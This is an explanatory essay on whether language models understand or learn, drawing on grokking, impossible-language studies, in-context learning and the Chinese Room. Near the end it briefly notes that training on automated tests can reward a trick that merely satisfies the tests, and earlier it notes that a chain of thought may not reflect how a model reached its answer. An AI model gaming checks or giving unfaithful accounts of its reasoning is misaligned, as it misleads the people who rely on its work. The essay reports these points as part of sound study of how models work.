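# Do language models understand the text they produce, and does it matter for deploying them safely?

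## What is being asked when people ask whether a language model understands?

A large language model (a model, for short) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People use them to answer questions, write software, summarise medical records and suggest diagnoses, and in short conversations they often cannot tell the output from a person's. Computer scientists, linguists and philosophers still disagree about whether any of this amounts to understanding. The disagreement matters in practice because people now give these systems work that they would once have given only to someone who understood it.

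Much of the disagreement over whether language models understand text arises because people mean different things by the question. Some want to know whether words mean anything to a model, and others want to know whether it will handle cases unlike any in its training. Evidence that matters a lot for the second question can be nearly irrelevant to the first. Knowing what a model does when it writes helps in deciding what to ask about it.

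### How a model writes

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The pieces need not mean anything. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary (359, 71 and 66291). The network turns each number into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers. In the usual design, the transformer, a mechanism called attention adjusts each token's vector using the vectors of other tokens. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both sports and animals and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. After the last layer, the network produces a score for every token in the vocabulary.

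A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_V)]

where V is the size of the vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1.

Suppose a doctor types in that a patient has lost weight, is exhausted, craves salt, and has darker skin than a year ago although she has stayed out of the sun. The text so far ends with "The most likely diagnosis is". If the vocabulary held only three tokens, "Addison's", "cancer" and "depression", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the whole computation again on the longer text,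 until it draws a token that marks the end.

With these numbers, sampling would name depression in about one run in eleven, using the same network and the same notes. The operator can also change the odds without changing the network. Dividing the scores by a "temperature" of 0.5 before the softmax, for example, changes the probabilities to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, therefore separates the distribution a model has learned from the samples people see. A single answer, whether brilliant or foolish, is weak evidence about the distribution.

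The scores depend on the network's weights, billions of adjustable numbers, and training sets these. In pretraining the network works through real text and predicts each next token, and the training program measures the loss

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

which is the average, over N tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. If the doctor's sentence had come from a textbook and continued with "Addison's", the loss on that token would be 0.41; had it continued with "depression", 2.41. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over trillions of words. What results is a base model. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe it as good at continuing text in plausible ways and unreliable at following instructions.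 Given the patient's notes, it might well continue with the notes of another patient.

Post-training turns a pretrained network into something a doctor could use. Developers train the network further on examples of good answers, on human ratings of competing answers, and on tasks whose results a program can check. Lin points out that this training alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it changes more than the model's surface behavior.

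Many of the strongest models also write intermediate text, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. Every token a model writes becomes part of its next input, so the extra text adds steps of computation. Millière and Buckner report that this lets models solve serial problems that they cannot solve in a single pass through the network. It is far less clear whether the text accurately describes how the model reached its answer. They cite experiments in which the logical validity of the written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was correct, and others in which models did better after training on nonsensical steps.

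Most products then wrap the model in ordinary software, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness assembles the input, runs a search or code when the model's output calls for it, and feeds the result back in. This can have a large effect on performance. Lin mentions GeneGPT, which gave a model access to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

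The way people work with the system also matters, so a question about whether "it" understands medicine should specify whether "it" means the network, the product or the clinic. In a 2024 randomised trial that Lin describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. A second trial used the same cases, but the doctor and the model assessed each one separately before the model wrote a synthesis. Doctors in that trial scored 82–85%, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources.

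Millière and Buckner reject the argument that a language model cannot understand because it only predicts tokens. They call this the redescription fallacy and say that people who make it commit two mistakes. They overlook post-training, which optimises the network for things other than prediction, and they mistake the objective that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does. The objection seems right, but rebutting one argument against understanding does not show that models understand. Millière and Buckner also accept that architecture and training data can limit what a model can compute or represent.

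### Learning, understanding, intelligence, consciousness

People conflate whether a language model learns, whether it is intelligent and whether it understands, but the answers can differ. Whether a model learns depends on whether fitting it to text gave it abilities in a way that counts as learning. A spam filter learns in the engineering sense, but nobody thinks it understands fraud. Whether a model is intelligent depends roughly on how many kinds of problem it can solve and how readily it takes on new ones. Understanding is narrower because it is always understanding of something. A model, like a person, might understand sorting algorithms well and kidney disease badly, and a verdict on models in general would hide this difference.

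Consciousness concerns experience, or whether being the system feels like anything. The patient with darkened skin feels her illness but may not understand it, while her doctor understands it without feeling it, so experiencing a thing and understanding it can occur separately. Someone could still object that the doctor is conscious, and that understanding requires at least some experience. *Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) rejects that assumption by separating the structure of a meaning from conscious access to it. The objection is stronger for some words than for others. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022), a widely cited survey, uses the example of "tickle", which people understand by connecting the word with a sensation that a model has never had.

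The distinction between understanding and consciousness matters for answering this question. Millière and Buckner see an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current models are unlikely to be conscious, in part because transformers lack features that leading theories treat as necessary, such as feedback loops that maintain internal states. The public is less sure. In a survey Millière and Buckner cite, 67% of US adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. If understanding required consciousness, the expert consensus would nearly settle that current models don't understand, and no test of their competence could change that answer.

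Most of the research uses "understanding" in a sense that can be tested, which Lin calls functional understanding. This is the ability to use information about a subject correctly across varied and new cases, regardless of what the system is made of or whether it feels anything. Lin says current models have a good deal of this ability in limited domains but lack human-like, experiential understanding. Not everyone accepts that the functional kind counts as understanding. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, the philosopher Cheryl Chen held that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not".

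### Sentences and subjects, reading and writing

Understanding a sentence is different from understanding its subject. Most adults understand the sentence "Her sodium is low because her adrenal glands have failed," but few could say why failed adrenal glands lower sodium. An endocrinologist who knows no Finnish understands the disease but cannot follow a Finnish leaflet about it. Philosophers make further distinctions. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, lists understanding *that* something is so, understanding *why* it is so, and understanding a whole subject matter. Wei also repeats a standard example of the gap between knowing and understanding, in which a child whose parents have told her that faulty wiring caused a fire knows why the house burned down but cannot explain how wiring starts a fire.

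Doubts about whether a model understands sentences concern grounding, the connection between words and the things they refer to, while doubts about whether it understands a subject concern how it handles changes to a case. The two doubts are partly connected. If "adrenal" refers to nothing when a model writes it, it is hard to see how the model could understand adrenal glands. Some philosophers would argue in the other direction, that knowing how "adrenal", "sodium" and "cortisol" relate to one another is most of what it takes to understand those words.

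Understanding a text one reads also differs from understanding a text one has written. We rarely question whether people understand what they write. Chen remarks that when human beings express a thought, this implies that they understand it, and anyone who writes a lucid page on Addison's disease has presumably understood the disease. The inference is weaker for a model, because its training text will have contained many such pages. A good page may show that the model can apply a general account of the disease, or only that it can produce the kind of page that usually follows such a request. Reading is often the harder test. A tester can give the model a new patient's notes and see whether it catches the one detail that does not fit. Another test combines reading and writing by asking the model about a consequence of its own explanation that it did not spell out.

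### What understanding might consist in

*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) hypothesizes that the concept of understanding arose as an efficient way to find robust competence, so that people could decide whom to rely on (can this pilot fly the plane?) and whom to learn from. If that is correct, philosophical accounts of understanding can also be read as proposals about what makes competence robust. Each sets a different requirement for saying that a model that has just suggested Addison's disease understands the diagnosis.

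On one family of accounts, understanding why something happens means grasping its causes and being able to say what would happen if they were different. In Addison's disease, for example, the adrenal glands fail. They make too little aldosterone, the hormone that keeps salt in the body, so the patient loses salt and craves it. They also make too little cortisol, so the pituitary gland at the base of the brain releases more of the hormone ACTH, which darkens the skin. Someone who grasps this can work out an unfamiliar case. If the pituitary had failed instead, ACTH would be low, the skin would not darken, and the salt balance would mostly hold, because aldosterone depends mainly on a different signal. A model that understands in this sense must change its answers correctly when the causes change.

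Wei's formalism makes the demand exact. Write t : φ for "t explains φ", and K_i for "i knows that". Knowing why φ is then

∃t K_i(t : φ)

or, in words, there is some explanation that i knows to explain φ. An earlier logic of Wei's treats understanding why as

∃t₁ ∃t₂ K_i(t₂ : (t₁ : φ))

so that i must also have a second explanation, of why the first one explains. A model that attaches "because her adrenal glands have failed" to every case of darkened skin and salt craving satisfies the first formula at most. To satisfy the second it needs the part about ACTH.

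Another tradition defines understanding by the abilities it brings. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, cite the philosopher Alison Hills, among others, for the view that understanding lets an agent handle new circumstances and predict what would happen in hypothetical cases. Mitchell and Krakauer give a longer list of what human concepts make possible: robust prediction, generalisation, analogy, reasoning about how things might have been, testing hypotheses by intervening, and explaining oneself to others. On this account, the model must do more than name the disease. It should predict the blood results, choose the test that would rule out the main rival diagnosis, explain the illness to the patient, and notice when a colleague's explanation is wrong. The account is attractive because people can check these abilities without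 looking inside the model. But it does not specify how many of them are enough or how reliable they must be, and a system with an enormous memory might pass many of the tests by recall.

Beckmann and Queloz build on Wittgenstein's description of understanding as "seeing connections" because it suggests something to look for inside a network. They distinguish three tiers of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when one internal pattern of activity (a feature) responds to the many forms in which a single thing appears, so that "Addison's disease", "primary adrenal insufficiency" and a plain description of the symptoms all activate it. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it links such features into facts, such as that this patient takes steroids, and updates those facts as it reads further into the patient's notes. It has principled understanding when it stops relying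 on memorised facts and instead uses a compact mechanism that connects them.

That last tier is close to the view that understanding is compression. Ptolemy's astronomy needed circles upon circles, Kepler replaced them with ellipses, and Newton derived the ellipses from a short law. Mitchell and Krakauer think human understanding generally moves in this direction. In the clinic, a student who knows the hormonal explanation can discard the list of symptoms and rebuild it when needed. To understand in this sense, a model would have to produce its answers from something shorter than a catalogue of cases. But a short explanation can leave out too much. Wei gives the example of explaining a forest fire as "lightning, or arson, or a campfire, or a power line", which covers every possibility but loses the information about which cause was at work. "Something hormonal" is likewise too vague to explain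 the patient's illness.

A good doctor understands medicine on all of these accounts, because the doctor knows the causes, has the abilities, sees the connections and grasps the rule. A language model may satisfy some accounts and not others. A model that answered every examination question from a vast store of patterns would satisfy the ability account but fail the compression account. Another might contain a neat general mechanism and still go wrong because cruder rules of thumb overrode it. Beckmann and Queloz find that sophisticated mechanisms and shallow rules of thumb coexist in the same network. Two people who agree on the facts about a model can therefore disagree about whether it understands, if they use different accounts.

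Understanding also comes in degrees. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth in orbit understands why the Earth orbits the Sun by the standards of a primary school, but not by those of an astrophysics seminar. Wei writes U_i^n φ for "i meets the nth standard for understanding why φ". Whoever meets a stronger standard meets all the weaker ones, and ideal understanding means meeting every finite standard, which presumably nobody does. The useful questions about a model are then which standard it meets and which standard its job requires.

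A doctor might try to set aside the question of understanding and ask only whether she can trust the model on this patient. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that she cannot avoid the question for long. She consulted the model because the case was unusual. The model's record on similar cases would help if she could tell which cases were similar, but that depends on the causes of the illness, which she is trying to find out. She will therefore end up asking whether the model's answers depend on the factors that affect the disease, whether they would still be right if details of the case changed, and whether the model has condensed its cases into a rule. The argument is good when she has nothing else to go on. Here, though, she could measure the patient's cortisol and ACTH, and the result would tell her whether to act on the suggestion even if she didn't know whether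 the model understood the case.

### How the debate divides

Mitchell and Krakauer report that, until a few years before their survey, AI researchers generally accepted that their systems did not understand the data they processed. Of the 480 natural language processing researchers who answered a 2022 poll, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed. The split shows how contested the matter is, but the question was about what is possible in principle, and the word "non-trivial" left respondents free to use different accounts of understanding.

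The survey reduces the dispute to three questions. Is it a category error to say that these systems understand, because it confuses links between words with links between words and experience? Or do the systems, even without physical experience, build something like the mental models that people use? If they do not, could their correlations, at a scale no human can take in, produce abilities equivalent to understanding, or a new, non-human form of it? The authors expect different kinds of understanding to suit different problems. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) notes that the survey does not define understanding, and proposes a framework in which the term's meaning depends on the questions, answers and explanations at issue.

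Some of the survey is out of date. Its main examples are GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM, and it says that the systems of the day showed only "limited sparks" of robust generalisation and reasoning about alternatives. By 2025, as Keller and Eisenmann record, models had performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Such results bear on the second and third questions but not on the first, because someone who thinks that understanding is the wrong category for a text predictor will think so at any level of performance. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition*, still describe an impasse between "genuine understanding" and "pattern matching", and blame it partly on the habit of describing models through human metaphors.

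Defenders hold that models understand at least some of what they write, citing the breadth of what models can do and the structures researchers have found inside them. Sceptics deny this. Some argue that successes based on surface correlations fail when those correlations no longer hold, and others that text alone cannot connect words to things. *Language writ large*, a 2025 article, makes the second argument, claiming that models completely lack the sensorimotor grounding through which people connect words to their referents. A third position, the set-aside view, is that decisions about deploying a model should rest on its measured behaviour and on safeguards, without settling whether it understands. The computer scientist Stratos Idreos came close to this view when he told the Harvard Gazette that specialised models might one day identify cures for rare diseases without knowing what a disease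 is, and that this would be useful whether or not it counted as understanding.

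## Does fitting a model to text count as learning?

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave what became the standard definition of machine learning in a 1997 textbook. A program learns a task from experience if its performance on the task, by a given measure, improves with that experience. For a language model, the experience could be the training text, the task could be predicting the next token in text outside the training text, and the measure could be the average loss. That loss falls as training goes on, so the model learns. It also learns if the task is answering medical exam questions and the measure is the share it gets right.

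The definition is easy to meet because it puts no conditions on how the program improves. Critics who deny that models learn usually require more. In a 2023 New York Times essay, the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull argued that human minds look for explanations, while systems like ChatGPT pick up correlations. They also argued that people can acquire only certain kinds of language, so a system that would pick up any kind is not learning language as people do. Another objection is that models stop learning once training ends. If a doctor corrects a model's dosage error, the model may well repeat it in a new conversation, because the correction didn't change its weights.

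### Memorising and generalising

The complaint about correlations is easiest to examine on a task simple enough for researchers to work out how the network does it. One such task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock, so 8 + 7 = 3 modulo 12.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables of operations like this one, with part of each table missing. Each number entered the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7. In their most dramatic run, the network trained on half the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed close to chance until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to get nearly everything right. They called this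 late jump "grokking" and found it typical of the operations they tried, including addition, when the training set was barely large enough. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y, the jump never came, and the network only memorised the equations it was given, even with 95% of the table to train on.

By Mitchell's definition, a network at step 10,000 of the division run has learned the training equations but not division, so saying that a system "has learned" isn't much use without saying what it has learned.

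Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what changes inside the network. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113 and found that it came to represent numbers as angles.

The method is easier to follow on a 12-hour clock, where each hour takes up 30 degrees. The number 8 sits at 240° and 7 at 210°. Together they make 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, and 90° is where the 3 is. The network holds each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, so it combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

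cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

With A = 240° and B = 210°, the cosine of the sum is (−0.5)(−0.87) − (−0.87)(−0.5) = 0, and the sine is (−0.87)(−0.87) + (−0.5)(−0.5), which is 1 up to rounding. Only 90° has that cosine and sine. The network then scores each possible answer c, at angle C, as cos(A + B − C). The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, opposite 3 on the clock, scores −1.

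That leaves the neighbours uncomfortably close, and with 113 numbers on the dial they would score 0.998. The network gets round this by using several dials at once, each with its own spacing. Suppose a second clock moves its hand 150° per hour. On that clock 3 still scores 1, but 2 and 4 score −0.87. Adding the two clocks gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and 1 for the closest rivals, which are now 1 and 5. Nanda and colleagues' network used five dials, and its score for an answer c to the sum a + b was roughly

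score(c) = Σ α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

where the α_k are weights on the dials. This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. To check that the network depended on the dials, the researchers deleted parts of its output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while deleting almost everything except the five cut it by 70%.

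They could also watch the circuit form. In the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the rotation circuit grew, but results on unseen sums hardly changed. Those results jumped only afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. Weight decay, which steadily pushes weights towards smaller values, drove this process because the rotation circuit solves the task with smaller weights than storing each answer separately would require. Anyone testing the network from outside at 9,000 passes would therefore have concluded that it had only memorised answers, even though the general method was nearly complete inside it.

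The delay seems to be incidental. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on image and language tasks and removed it from arithmetic. Rotation with these particular dials is also not the only solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for the same sums. For multiplication, according to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the network uses logarithms to turn the problem into addition, as a slide rule does. Researchers had seen no tidy mechanism there because they were using a mathematical tool suited to addition. Failing to find a rule inside a network is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

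These networks are tiny, and Nanda and colleagues warn that analyzing even one took a great deal of manual work, though researchers have since found circuits in large models too. But the experiments rule out the general claim that fitting a network to examples can only produce a list of correlations between inputs and answers. Training can also produce a procedure that works on cases outside the examples. The experiments don't settle whether such a procedure amounts to an explanation. The network computes a + b correctly but cannot explain why rotation works, much as a child can carry the one for years before she understands place value.

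### Possible and impossible languages

Children learn their first language quickly and from fairly little speech. Chomsky has long argued that this is because they are born with strong expectations about what a language can be like. Grammar rules in human languages depend on how words group into phrases. Linguists know of no language with a rule such as "put the verb's ending four words after the verb", although it is simple to state. They call languages built on such rules "impossible", meaning no child could acquire them in the normal way. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull hold that systems like ChatGPT "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible".

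If they are right, a model's success with English reveals little about English. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) rejects this argument but explains it with Ptolemy's epicycles. Adding enough circles to other circles will reproduce any orbit, so astronomers could not learn from the good fit why planets move as they do.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, noticed that the only experiment the critics cited for their claim concerned an older type of network. They systematically altered English text to make a set of impossible languages, and trained a new copy of GPT-2 small, a 2019 transformer, from scratch on each. For some languages, they shuffled the words of every sentence at random. For others, they shuffled the words by a fixed rule, reversed all or part of the sentence, or moved the verb's ending.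 In one language with moved verb endings, "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" became "He clean his very messy bookshelf S", with four words between the verb and its singular marker.

The main measure was perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Ordinary English had the lowest perplexity throughout training, and randomly shuffled English had the highest. The gap from ordinary English was much smaller for the reversed languages and tiny for the late-marker ones. Kallini and colleagues therefore looked at the markers alone, and found that the models predicted them better when they came straight after the verb. The models still learned the counting rules, but less well. Kallini and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 more easily learns languages in which words that help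 predict one another are close together, as they usually are in human languages.

Critics reply that this finding depends on the wrong comparison. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that the random shuffles prove nothing and that GPT-2's success with some of the other impossible languages supports Chomsky. The first point is persuasive, because a random shuffle destroys the information in word order and so makes the text harder for any learner to predict. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) adds that Kallini and colleagues ranked their languages without saying which linguistic rules each one broke, or how many.

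The result may also be specific to English or to the way the models were set up. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, ran similar tests on nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. In 54 comparisons between a real language and an impossible version of it, the real one was easier for GPT-2 in 28, about what chance would give. In seven of the nine languages, fully reversed text was at least as easy as the original. Difficulty also didn't separate the real languages as a group from the impossible ones, since Russian and Italian were harder than every impossible version of the other seven languages.

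This challenge is serious, but it has weaknesses. One of the alterations only swapped the first and third words of each sentence. Perplexity averages over all the words, so a change to two of them will barely show. Kallini and colleagues measured the altered words separately, but Ziv and colleagues did not. They also used a different tokenizer and different training settings, and concede that these could have affected the results, but they argue that a real preference for human languages should not be so fragile. Architecture also matters. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, gave contrasting results, so there may be no single answer for "such systems".

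On this evidence, the strong claim that models learn every language equally well is false, because GPT-2 had more trouble with the randomly shuffled languages. The claim that matters more to Chomsky, that models can learn languages no child could, looks true. GPT-2 has at most a mild preference for human grammar, while children seem to have a powerful one. That is a good reason to doubt that it learns as a child does, but a poor reason to deny that it has learned English. An adult can master a cipher that no child would pick up as a mother tongue, and she has still learned it even if she could have learned a stranger one.

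Futrell and Mahowald offer direct evidence that models learn grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. GPT-2 gives the right verb the higher probability in all but a few such cases, while people asked to produce the verb get it right about 85% of the time. The options compared must be closely matched because raw probability is a bad guide to grammar. GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" a probability 64 times higher than "The ancient crustaceans expired" because its words are more common. Futrell and Mahowald also grant that some successes come from shallow rules of thumb, and that a program that only counts short runs of words does fairly well on parts of one standard grammar test.

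Their opponents think that none of this bears on human language. Johan Bolhuis and colleagues, writing in Nature in 2024, claimed that models produce impossible languages at least as well as natural ones, and others point out that models need far more text than any child hears. Futrell and Mahowald reply that models are not a complete theory of language but do prove what a learner can get from text. This limited claim seems right. As recently as 2015, linguists wrote that statistical methods could not separate certain grammatical questions from ungrammatical ones unless someone built in the right structures. A network that learns such distinctions from text alone refutes that kind of claim, regardless of how children learn them.

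### Learning from the prompt

Suppose a doctor pastes in five referral letters labelled with her clinic's urgency codes, then a sixth without a code, and the model fills in the right one. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes it both as an exciting new type of learning and as conditioning that activates the right part of the knowledge already in the network. According to the paper, the ability first appeared in models with around 100 billion parameters and now occurs in smaller models too.

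*When Context Sticks* (2026) sets out a common way of combining the two descriptions. Training is an outer loop that adjusts the weights over a huge range of tasks. Reading the prompt is an inner loop, in which the examples change only the network's internal activity. How much the inner loop adds is still disputed.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, think that it mostly picks out a task. They treat the pretraining text as a mixture of many hidden tasks and prove that, under mild assumptions, a few examples are enough to identify which one the prompt calls for. The idea can be put in terms of odds. Suppose the clinic uses "green" for urgent and "red" for routine, the reverse of the usual meaning, and that the model starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the usual one. Suppose too that each example is nine times as likely under the reversed meaning.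 After n examples, the odds in favour of the reversed meaning are

9ⁿ / 99

which is 0.8 after two examples and 7.4 after three. The model would go on misreading the codes for two letters and then switch. It would have acquired no new idea, only settled on one that it already had.

Experiments suggest that models responding to a prompt rely mostly on what they learned in pretraining, but not entirely. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that predictions almost always depend on the labels in the prompt and that models can learn new tasks from it. They also found that models struggle to fully overcome preferences acquired in pretraining, and that models give some information in a prompt more weight than the rest. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) gives an example of how much pretraining contributes.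 A few English sentences with their Spanish translations will get a model to translate, though those few pairs could not teach anyone Spanish. But the same paper describes cases that look like "real learning", where the model infers a rule from a range of possibilities too large for it to have learned each one beforehand.

Learning and conditioning partly overlap. In the example with the codes, conditioning makes performance improve with experience, which is all that Mitchell's definition requires. *Nested Learning* (2025) also defines in-context learning broadly, as a model's ability to adapt to and learn from a given context. The better objection is that the gain does not last. Once the letters are out of the prompt, the model is back at 99 to 1. A product can reduce this problem by saving notes and pasting them into later prompts, which would help the doctor who had to correct the same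 dosage twice. The model will follow the notes, but years of using them will not make it any more experienced.

### "It only predicts the next token"

Many people would object that a language model only predicts the next token. Van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, discusses a careful version of this argument by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan. On Shanahan's account, someone who asks a model for the capital of the Netherlands is really asking which word is likely to come next, given the statistics of the training text. "Amsterdam" is likely, so we need not credit the model with any knowledge of geography. Van Dijk answers that this leaves out how the network arrives at "Amsterdam". Networks trained to predict words come to represent the grammatical structure of a sentence and relations of meaning between words, although nobody trained them to do either.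 He adds that one can accept this without believing that models really understand.

The modular addition experiments support him. Nanda and colleagues trained their network throughout only to predict the symbol after the equals sign. The network first did this on the training sums by memorising the answers, and later by using the rotation circuit. "It only predicts the next symbol" was true at both stages, so no one could have used that description to tell whether the network could do a sum it had never seen. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* makes the same point about medicine, where a purely mathematical description fits a model that uses a robust procedure just as well as one that relies on a fragile rule of thumb.

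A language model can't work only by looking up what came next the last time it saw the same passage, because there are too many possible passages. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of just 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Almost every longer passage a model is given is new to it, so it must generalise somehow, though it may generalise badly. *against llm reductionism* argues on broader grounds that people should stop describing language models as "look-up table", "pattern matching" or "stochastic parrot".

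In a February 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues, like Millière and Buckner, that the argument confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but a person doing algebra is not thinking about reproduction. The brain also learns largely by predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors, he says, a theory known as predictive coding. A child learns to add partly because addition predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". If predicting the next input does not stop the child from really adding, it does not by itself stop a model from doing so.

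Alexander's analogy shows that "cannot think" doesn't follow from "shaped by prediction". It doesn't establish that models and people are alike inside. Predictive coding is an unsettled theory of the brain, and Alexander himself calls the parallel close rather than exact. He also defers discussing the differences between tokens and sensations, which matter a great deal to anyone who doubts that text can connect words to things. Nor can we use the argument to determine what a particular model has learned, since prediction produced a circuit for addition modulo 113 but memorised answers for x³ + xy² + y.

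For current models the premise is out of date as well. When developers train on checked results, no token that a person wrote serves as the right answer. The model might write sixteen attempts at a piece of software, and a program runs tests on each one. If three pass, training adjusts the weights to make the tokens of those three more probable and those of the failures less so. Where pretraining lowers the loss, this training raises the expected reward

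E[R(y)], with y drawn from the model's own distribution

where R(y) is 1 if attempt y passes and 0 if it fails. The network still produces a probability for every token, but these are no longer forecasts of what some author wrote. They determine what the model will write, and a line of reasoning that appears nowhere in the training text can become more likely because it worked.

Rewarding models for passing automated checks takes them beyond imitation. On Mitchell's definition, they have learned to write working software if they pass more tests on new problems after this training. But the training does not guarantee a sound method, because a program that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to a valid derivation, a lucky guess and a trick that happens to satisfy the tests.

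## Can a system trained on text know what the words mean?

The network that learned addition modulo 113 worked with arbitrary symbols, and nothing in its training tied them to numbers. If Nanda and colleagues had used the same table to record the turns of a dial with 113 notches, training would have produced the same circuit. Similarly, a language model may use the word "cortisol" flawlessly, but does the word mean anything to the model, or only to the people who read it?

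Philosophers argued about this long before language models existed. Some sceptical arguments, though not the most famous one, depend on the system having only text to learn from, so connecting it to a camera or a laboratory might answer them.

### The Chinese Room

In the late 1970s, researchers at Yale had a program that answered questions about short stories. In one kind of story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story never mentions whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could infer that he had not. Some AI researchers claimed that such programs literally understood the stories. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle tested this claim by imagining himself doing the program's work.

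Searle knows no Chinese. He sits locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing and a rule book in English, which identifies the characters by their shapes alone. People pass in more Chinese, he looks up which characters to pass back, and after some practice nobody outside can tell his replies from a native speaker's. To him they are still squiggles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *The Chinese Room Argument*, sets out the reasoning roughly like this:

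- If running the right program is enough for understanding, some program for Chinese would make anything that runs it understand Chinese.
- Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
- So running the right program is not enough for understanding.

Defenders of the "systems reply" accept that Searle would not understand Chinese, but they think the whole system, including the rule book and his notes, would. In their view he is only one part of it, like the processor in a computer. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know the Chinese word for hamburger. He added that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, we would have to say that stomachs understand, since one can describe digestion as information processing too.

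Memorising the rules doesn't settle the matter, because something could go on in Searle's head that he does not understand. The philosopher David Cole suggested asking the room, in Chinese, how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. Searle's own memories and opinions would play no part in the replies. If anybody in the room understands Chinese, it is somebody other than Searle, so we cannot infer from his ignorance that nobody does. This objection seems to succeed, but it only removes a reason to deny that the room understands, without giving a reason to think it does.

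Scale also makes the thought experiment hard to trust. To run a model with 100 billion weights by hand, Searle would need about 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token. Working nonstop at one operation a second, he would take more than 6,000 years to write the first token. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed with him that the room does not understand, but compared his argument to waving a magnet in a dark room, seeing no light, and concluding that light cannot be electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce such waves, but they oscillate too slowly to see. Searle would say that speed and size don't matter, because the system would still only be manipulating symbols.

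Other critics concede that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, and propose putting it in a robot with a camera and arms, so that it could learn "hamburger" as a child does. Searle replied by imagining himself inside the robot. The camera's signals would reach him as more symbols, and some of the symbols he sent out would move the robot's legs, but he would know none of this. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this rules out only one kind of link between a symbol and a hamburger, one that runs through a person who doesn't know what he is doing. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on AI, added that Searle's reasoning would also count against brains understanding anything, because the chemicals that pass between neurons mean nothing in themselves.

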